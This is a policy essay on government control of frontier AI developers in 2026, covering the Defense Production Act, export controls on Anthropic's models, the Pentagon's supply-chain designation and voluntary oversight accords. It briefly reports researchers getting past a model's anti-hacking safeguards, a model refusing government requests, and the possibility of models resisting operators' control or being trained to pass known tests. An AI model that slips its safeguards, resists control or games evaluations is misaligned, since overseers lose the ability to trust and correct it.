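Supporters of an international laboratory often compare it to CERN, the European physics centre near Geneva, where member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. The best argument for such a laboratory is that it could end the race between countries as well as between companies. If American, European and perhaps Chinese scientists worked in the same building, no government would have to fear that another had made a secret breakthrough there. Smaller countries would also get access to models they could never afford to train, and no single supplier or government could withdraw their right to use them.

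The versions differ on whether anyone outside the laboratory could build the most advanced AI. A 2023 proposal would ban building it anywhere except in a Multinational AGI Consortium. Yoshua Bengio, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), preferred a network of public-interest laboratories in several democracies, partly so that no single government could misuse the results. Only the first version would stop a race, because companies outside Bengio's network could keep competing with it.

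Money is again a difficulty. CERN's annual budget is well under $2 billion, less than the four American companies now spend each day on buildings and equipment. A shared laboratory at the frontier would need hundreds of times CERN's budget, unless the ban on everyone else let it work more slowly.

Mistrust between governments is a major obstacle to an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN. CERN publishes its results and does no military work, whereas members of an AI laboratory would be sharing technology that each could use against the others. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear work. The plan failed because the Soviet Union refused to accept inspections before the Americans gave up their weapons. An agreement among the United States and its allies would be easier to reach, but it would exclude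 China, whose progress they fear most.

### The Defense Production Act, title by title

A government can direct a company without buying it. The American law that people mention most often is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* points out that the act covers much more than commandeering factories. Three of the act's original seven titles, or parts, are still in use, and Congress has to renew most of their powers every few years.

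Title I lets the government put its orders first, and companies generally have to accept them. It also lets the President allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. For AI, this could mean supplying the Pentagon with chips or cloud computing before other customers. In 2024, the commission recommended a "DX" rating, the highest priority a Title I order can have.

Title III lets the government finance production by making loans, promising to buy a product before anyone has made it, or installing equipment in private factories. The government could use these powers to expand the supply of chips or electrical transformers, but they would give it little influence over an AI model.

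Title VII of the Defense Production Act contains most of the Act's other powers. It lets officials demand information about an industry. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order that made AI developers report large training runs and safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Title VII also gives competitors antitrust protection for government-approved agreements, which could help developers coordinate security measures. It is also the legal basis for US reviews of foreign takeovers.

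Nationalisation would almost certainly need a new law. Ackerman calls the Defense Production Act a lever for confiscation, but the title that allowed the government to seize property expired in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills without Congress's permission, even though American troops were fighting in Korea.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms within days. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described this as a way of forcing the company to give up its limits on how its AI could be used. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote the next day that whether the move would be legal depended on what exactly the government wanted (Rozenshtein, 2026).

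An order to supply an existing model before serving other customers is close to how the law has always been used. An order to sell it without the usual conditions is more legally doubtful. An order to retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests would make the company create a new product, perhaps against its engineers' judgement, and a court might see that as forced speech. The Pentagon used a supply-chain risk designation instead, so no court has had to decide these questions about AI.

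### A stake in the company

A share in a company gives the government only as much control as its terms allow. A non-voting share brings in money but gives the government no say in decisions. An ordinary share carries a vote, though a tenth of the votes is seldom enough to decide anything. A "golden share" carries a veto over particular decisions, and the Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025. In the same year the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs an American rare-earth mine, to get a supply of magnets that did not depend on China. By June 2026 a Senate defence panel wanted an oversight board, regular briefings and limits on such deals, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

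Trump said that month that he wanted AI companies to give something back to the public, possibly shares. OpenAI then proposed a 5% government stake, worth about $42.6 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). That is about $125 of stock for each American, which would pay roughly $6 a year at the 5% payout Sanders has in mind.

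A stake this small matters more to the company than to the public. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks a limited, non-controlling stake could give AI companies political cover while much of the public distrusts them. Kalash means this partly as a recommendation, but it is also a reason for suspicion. Nathan Sanders and Schneier expect the companies to gain more from favourable policies than they give up in shares. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, which supports part-ownership, warns that the industry could take over the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Bernie Sanders soon after the announcement and agreed with some public ownership, but not with a 50% stake.

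### The June 2026 export controls

In 2026, the administration exerted its strongest control over a frontier model through export controls, without taking shares or needing a new law. Export controls require companies to get a licence before they send sensitive goods or technology abroad. Until June, officials had used them in AI almost entirely for chips, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

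On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

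David Sacks said the trick made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the trick had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which people already knew about and other public models could also find.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff, from using two of its models. Officials gave no details of their security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

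Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence and takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis uncertain. Officials relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from every country.

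It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. The government's best counterargument is that a rival could extract some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

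When Anthropic later tested the reported trick on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code that had alarmed officials. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders could repeat the test, and no official has published contrary evidence. If the results are right, the order kept allies from using Fable while the same ability remained freely available from a Chinese company.

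The company nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocked the trick more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releasing future models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. Altman said he did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

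In 18 days, the administration gained influence over one frontier developer's future releases and probably made the others more careful. Sanders would need an act of Congress and half the company's shares to gain similar influence. But nobody outside the government knew what standard Anthropic had failed to meet, and the company had no hearing before it lost its newest products. Rozenshtein and Anthropic both concluded that Congress should write a proper procedure for blocking a model. The episode supports that conclusion better than it supports giving officials more informal power.

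### Who would control the project

All the state-led proposals must address the risk that the government will misuse the technology. A leader who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and they may refuse. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of their work and would obey whoever controlled them. A single national project would put the best of these systems under one chain of command.

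In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively concluded that merging the Western projects would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. Several developers can expose each other's abuses and offer the public an alternative. Forethought was less sure about security, because a single project could be better protected but would also be a more tempting target.

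Aschenbrenner's supporters can answer that private companies may concentrate power too, and that a chief executive with a superintelligent system would face fewer checks than a president. This argument holds if one company gets far ahead, but it is weaker while several are close together, as they are now. Congress and the courts can check a president only if they can see what a secret project is doing.

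David Sacks has often said that he fears a future like George Orwell's *1984* more than one like the *Terminator* films. He worries that state and corporate power will fuse, with officials deciding what AI may say and companies helping them watch the public. Public ownership would make this easier, because the government would be regulator, customer and shareholder at once. A developer with government directors on its board would find it very hard to refuse a surveillance contract.

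Adam Thierer adds an economic objection in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, and rejects both. He argues that competition lets people discover which ideas work, whereas officials who own the industry would have to choose the firms and methods in advance. Anthropic's history supports his argument, because its founders left OpenAI after disagreeing about how to build AI. Under a single national project, they could not have left to start a competing developer. The argument is much weaker against a small non-voting stake, which would leave competition largely unchanged.

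The remaining objection, which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), is that an American race against China to build superintelligence would defeat itself. Supporters of the race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If China's leaders believe that too, they have strong reason to sabotage or attack the American project before it succeeds. A race would also leave less time to keep the technology under control, and success would give enormous power to whoever ran the project.

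Katzke and Futerman therefore think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back and races only because it fears the other will race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing, whatever the other did, so neither could rely on the other's promise to hold back. If they are right, the most useful thing a government could build is a reliable way to check on its rival. Inspectors could probably find a very large data centre by its power supply and heat. They would have much more trouble finding a better training method, which might fit in a short document and let a country do the same work with far fewer chips.

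## Who decides how the military may use a company's model

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on two uses of Claude, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued twice, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September, so it is still unclear under American law who decides how the military may use a company's model.

### The two exceptions

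American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Military users had looser terms than the public and could use it for foreign intelligence analysis or offensive cyber operations. But their terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

These limits were purely contractual, as Judge Rita Lin explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military typed into the model. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time, and it gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of checks.

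The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses.

Anthropic had a different reason for each exception. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to decide whom to kill, and it worried about what would happen if Claude were good at surveillance. Existing privacy laws were written when watching someone took a lot of work. A model could combine millions of people's location records, social media posts and travel histories into individual profiles, and much of that might be legal.

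On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, Michael had little room to offer one supplier an exception.

Michael later gave the court two examples of why the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic. He said that in a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic executives had told officials to call them in real time if the Pentagon needed an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic submitted press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Before the Pentagon punished the company, Amodei told officials there that Anthropic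 did not object to that use.

Anthropic probably meant the phone call as a concession, since a flat ban would have been stricter. But a commander would still have had to call a company for permission in the middle of an operation.

### The orders of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

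Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies got six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, to give up its investment in Anthropic and stop renting it computers.

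Civilian agencies obeyed within hours. The federal personnel office blocked Claude, and the head of the housing finance regulator announced that the agency was also dropping Anthropic's products.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk assessment was dated Monday 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed two designations under different laws on 3 March. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, when he sent Amodei new contract wording and told him, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems.

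Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. But *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service analysis by Harris and Cho, reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the orders. This growth does not show that the measures would have been harmless had they stayed in force, because Lin suspended them on 26 March, before many customers had to choose.

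### Two statutes and two results

Both designations let the Pentagon exclude a supplier, but Congress wrote the two laws differently. The table compares the parts that mattered most in court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
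| What the law protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Safeguards | A written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | The same written finding, plus notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which may come later in an emergency |
| Result | Lin cancelled the designation on 27 August | The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, by two votes to one |

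Lin read the first law as aimed at covert attacks by hostile parties, such as a foreign supplier hiding malicious code in a router. Anthropic had argued openly about a contract, and in her view a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by insisting on its terms.

She also found that the Pentagon had skipped its own safeguards. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company. The letters to Congress did not explain which milder measures officials had considered.

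The Pentagon's main technical claim had also failed. Michael's assessment warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, but a model on a military network stays the same until someone replaces it, and the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government's lawyers stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

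The D.C. Circuit appeals court reviewed the second designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that the law did not require a bad motive. Anthropic deliberately changes how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and the majority considered this manipulation, though Katsas accepted that the company did it with "noble intentions".

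The majority also pointed to evidence that Claude had refused government requests. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Katsas thought the Pentagon could still reasonably fear that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

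This fear has some basis, because testing cannot cover every situation that could arise in a war. Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same fear applies to every frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably designate any of them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent. She wrote that a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, and she did not believe Congress had intended that.

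The wording gives her some support. Lawyers often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the words before it, and "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious functions. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority rejected this argument because "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

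### Whether the Pentagon was punishing speech

The two courts may both have read their statutes correctly, since one statute refers to an "adversary" and the other to "any person", but that difference in wording cannot explain why they disagreed about free speech.

Both accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas argued from the timing that this campaigning did not prompt the designation. The Pentagon gave the company a contract even though it had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. Hegseth acted only when Anthropic rejected a term he considered essential.

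Lin relied more on what officials had written. Michael's assessment listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Hegseth attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in his post. Lin concluded that the administration had wanted to make a public example of a critic.

The two judgments are easier to reconcile because the courts reviewed different actions. The appeals court reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, and a failed negotiation is a plausible reason for that. Lin also reviewed Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors. A dispute over weapons hardly explains why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude, and the government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

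The courts also disagreed about due process, the Fifth Amendment right to fair treatment before the government takes something away. Lin held that the Pentagon should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard its reply before acting, because officials had not shown there was an emergency. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the company got prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterwards.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of work that contractors do for it. Contractors can still use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies can still buy it.

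### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, with either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to practically every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also accused the majority of excusing the Pentagon's failure to let the company respond first.

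A week later, former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to reconcile with Michael's reaction to the September ruling, which made the case sound significant. He wrote that soldiers would sleep better knowing that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

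By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases is a small sample, and appeals courts rarely grant requests for the full court to hear a case.

### Why the Pentagon wants the last word

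The Pentagon's best argument is that whoever decides how the military uses a model should be accountable to the public. Voters choose the President and Congress, who control the armed forces, and the courts can enforce the law against them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was not elected, and companies that make missiles do not get to approve the targets.

There is also a practical argument against letting suppliers set the limits. Even a limit that looks clear has difficult cases. A ship's defences may fire automatically at an incoming missile because no sailor could react in time, and it is debatable whether a model that helped aim them would count as part of an autonomous weapon. An analyst following a foreign terrorist may find that the suspect calls hundreds of Americans. Someone has to decide such cases quickly, often with secret information that the supplier does not have.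 If every supplier had its own limits, an officer using five suppliers' models would need to know five sets of rules.

In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military gets vital technology during a war.

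But "lawful" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The executive's own lawyers usually decide first what the law permits, sometimes in secret, and people under surveillance rarely learn enough to sue. Some uses are lawful only because Congress has never legislated on them. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data, including Americans', and did not think it needed a warrant. Searching such data by hand is slow, but with a capable model an agency could follow a large part of the population without breaking a rule that requires its uses to be lawful.

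Refusing to sell is also different from holding a veto. Hegseth told Amodei, correctly, that he had many other vendors. The accountability argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to switch suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but much less reason to punish the supplier afterwards.

### What a supplier can refuse

Neither court said that Anthropic had to sell Claude without limits, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. The company's position therefore rests partly on freedom of contract, which allows a manufacturer to decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe.

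Anthropic's case is strongest on autonomous weapons, because the company trained Claude, has studied its mistakes and can reasonably claim to know more about them than a new customer. Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from this knowledge and did not question the military's expertise in running operations. But the company's objection rests on reliability, so it would need a new one if better models passed tests that today's models fail.

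Surveillance is different because, although Anthropic knows what its models make possible, it has no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should give up for security. Even people who agree with Anthropic on that question should be uneasy about a company settling it, since the next company may have worse views.

A single company's limits do very little to protect the public, because the military can break them without being detected or switch to a competitor. If all the frontier developers had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have faced something close to a veto, and the accountability argument would have been much stronger.

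The September ruling makes that kind of united front less likely. Lyskawa (2026) writes in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. They might still object in private, but then neither Congress nor the public would hear about it.

### What OpenAI's limits add to the law

Hours after the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that the "safety layer" in the deal was "safety theater". He was angry and runs a competing company, so his description needs checking against the deal's terms.

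OpenAI accepted use of its model for all lawful purposes, subject to the company's limits. Under the wording it published, the Pentagon may not use the model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, but the clause does not forbid this use in other cases. On weapons, then, the Pentagon mostly promised to follow its existing rules.

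Such a promise still has some value. The Pentagon can relax its own policy at any time, but OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. If a court agreed, a later policy change would not loosen the contract. OpenAI also said it would supply the model only through the cloud and keep control of its safety filters. A drone that lost its connection could not use the model, and that is a more practical obstacle than a clause whose compliance nobody can monitor.

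The surveillance limit goes further. After criticism, OpenAI announced in early March that it had added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data the government had bought. Agencies generally consider such purchases lawful, so the ban adds a real restriction. It covers only deliberate tracking, however, which leaves room for an agency to collect a great deal about Americans while looking for someone else.

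OpenAI seems to have obtained limits on surveillance fairly close to those Anthropic wanted. One likely reason is that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's principle and then presented its limits as consistent with the law, whereas Anthropic insisted on its own judgement. OpenAI was also negotiating with an administration that had just lost its main supplier and needed another.

Less is public about Google's terms beyond the phrase "lawful operational use", which on its own adds nothing to existing law.

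### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on Pentagon policy. The main document in that policy is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

The directive permits these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might satisfy this requirement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon, even if no one approves each shot.

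Developers must test such weapons under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and again after significant changes. The weapons must work as intended within set limits of time and place, or else stop or ask for human input. Most need approval from three senior officials before development starts and again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as human-supervised ones that protect ships and bases from missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

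If Claude is as unreliable as Anthropic says, it should fail these tests. If the Pentagon applied the directive strictly, the result for now would be much the same as under Anthropic's limit on weapons. The main difference is who does the checking. One of the three officials who approve development is Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job also rewards speed.

The directive is an internal rule, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told the department to update its policy. Earlier defence laws require the department to tell Congress about changes to the directive within 30 days and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves. Congress would have to pass a law to stop a change.

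### Limits written by Congress

A law would avoid the main weaknesses of both positions. Elected representatives would set the limits in public, so no company would have to make moral judgments for the country. The limits would apply to every supplier, so they would remain in force if the military changed contractors. They would also cover open models that the military runs itself and any model it might train. A company could still ask for stricter terms, but the limits on military use would depend less on whether the military agreed to them.

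The FRONTIER Act would not do this job, because it does not count risks from lawful government activity.

Limits on military use of AI are hard to write well. A ban on "autonomous weapons" that covered missile defences would endanger sailors, and one with broad exceptions might change nothing. Congress also moves slowly and can't easily check compliance in secret programmes. Even so, in the defence law for fiscal 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

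In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a bill that would go further by barring the Pentagon from using AI to kill without human authorisation, to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions are close to Anthropic's exceptions.

The annual defence authorisation bill is the most promising way to pass such limits, because Congress has enacted one every year for more than six decades, even overriding Trump's veto in January 2021. The House and Senate had separate versions of the fiscal 2027 bill by July. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets many of their provisions as an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy, through new reporting duties and limits on officials' travel until they meet their objectives. Such provisions give Congress more information and some leverage,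 but they do not set rules for what the military may do with a model.

In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging Congress on 22 October to add "robust guardrails" to the bill. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December. Supporters of any limit it leaves out will have to try again in the new Congress.

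## Whether companies can be trusted to police themselves

No federal law requires a frontier developer to test a model before releasing it. The Trump administration has relied on two voluntary schemes instead. Since June 2026 it has invited developers to show the government their most capable models early, and in September it got six companies to promise that they would set up checks on their own work.

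### Early access for the government

Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that officials in Washington were alarmed when Anthropic decided in April 2026 to limit the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director bases this decision, the main one in the order, on classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can ask about a model it is still building. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sending it to "trusted partners", which the developer and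 officials choose together. These partners can then repair their own systems before criminals get the model.

The 30 days in the order are the period before the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. Most news reports described them as the period before public release.

An earlier draft of Trump's AI executive order allowed 90 days for a voluntary government review. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks each telephoned Trump shortly before he was due to sign it on 21 May, and he cancelled the ceremony, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). They argued that even a voluntary review of that length would slow American companies in the race with China. Industry executives had wanted about two weeks. Two of the three callers run companies that the government would be reviewing, so their lobbying was a poor basis for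 deciding how long the review should take. OpenAI, however, had supported the original order.

The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that resisted its operators' control, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies at the White House on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House does not plan to publish it, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. A developer could train a model to pass tests it had seen, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret, but not the procedure. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group,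 warned in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* that an opaque process would let an administration block a model for political reasons while claiming to do so for security.

A developer that refuses to take part breaks no rule, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took two Anthropic models offline. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic did not keep its commitments, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. OpenAI, which limited its own launch at the government's request that month, objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

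The early-access scheme is therefore legally voluntary, but developers face some pressure to join. Even so, at the start of July, Meta was still the only major American developer that had not agreed to share its models.

### Four layers of checking

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The title uses the administration's new name for AI of every kind.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of checks at any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

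1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

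The table compares these layers with the June order.

| Check | Who does it | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access under the June order | The NSA and other agencies | Officials, and the developer where they choose to share it | Nothing under the order itself |
| Internal controls | The developer's staff | The board committee | The developer should fix the problem |
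| Internal team | The developer's staff | The board committee | The developer should fix the problem |
| Outside evaluator | A firm the developer hires | The board committee | The committee should make sure the developer fixes the problem |
| Board committee | The developer's directors | Nobody outside the company has to | Nothing in the accord |

The outside evaluator, seemingly the toughest of these checks, assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer with weak controls could therefore pass if they work as designed. The former telecoms regulator Tom Wheeler similarly complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

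It is also unclear who may call themselves an auditor. Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*, though her firm sells accredited audits and would gain from a rule requiring them. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. That would remove much of the incentive to please the client. The same article reports that California passed the first law on audit standards in September, which may provide a benchmark for the voluntary audits.

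Board committees have real power over managers in many companies, but they have less at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who are meant to supervise him.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

Trump called the accord "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies examined the accord's wording. That committee's agreements have to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each "should" adopt the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove a breach. The negotiator found one firm use of "will", in a promise to hold regular meetings on safety standards. Musk described those meetings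 as "generally grading each other's homework", as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026).

The negotiator may have been slightly too harsh, since the accord also contains a sentence that is closer to a promise: "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces it.

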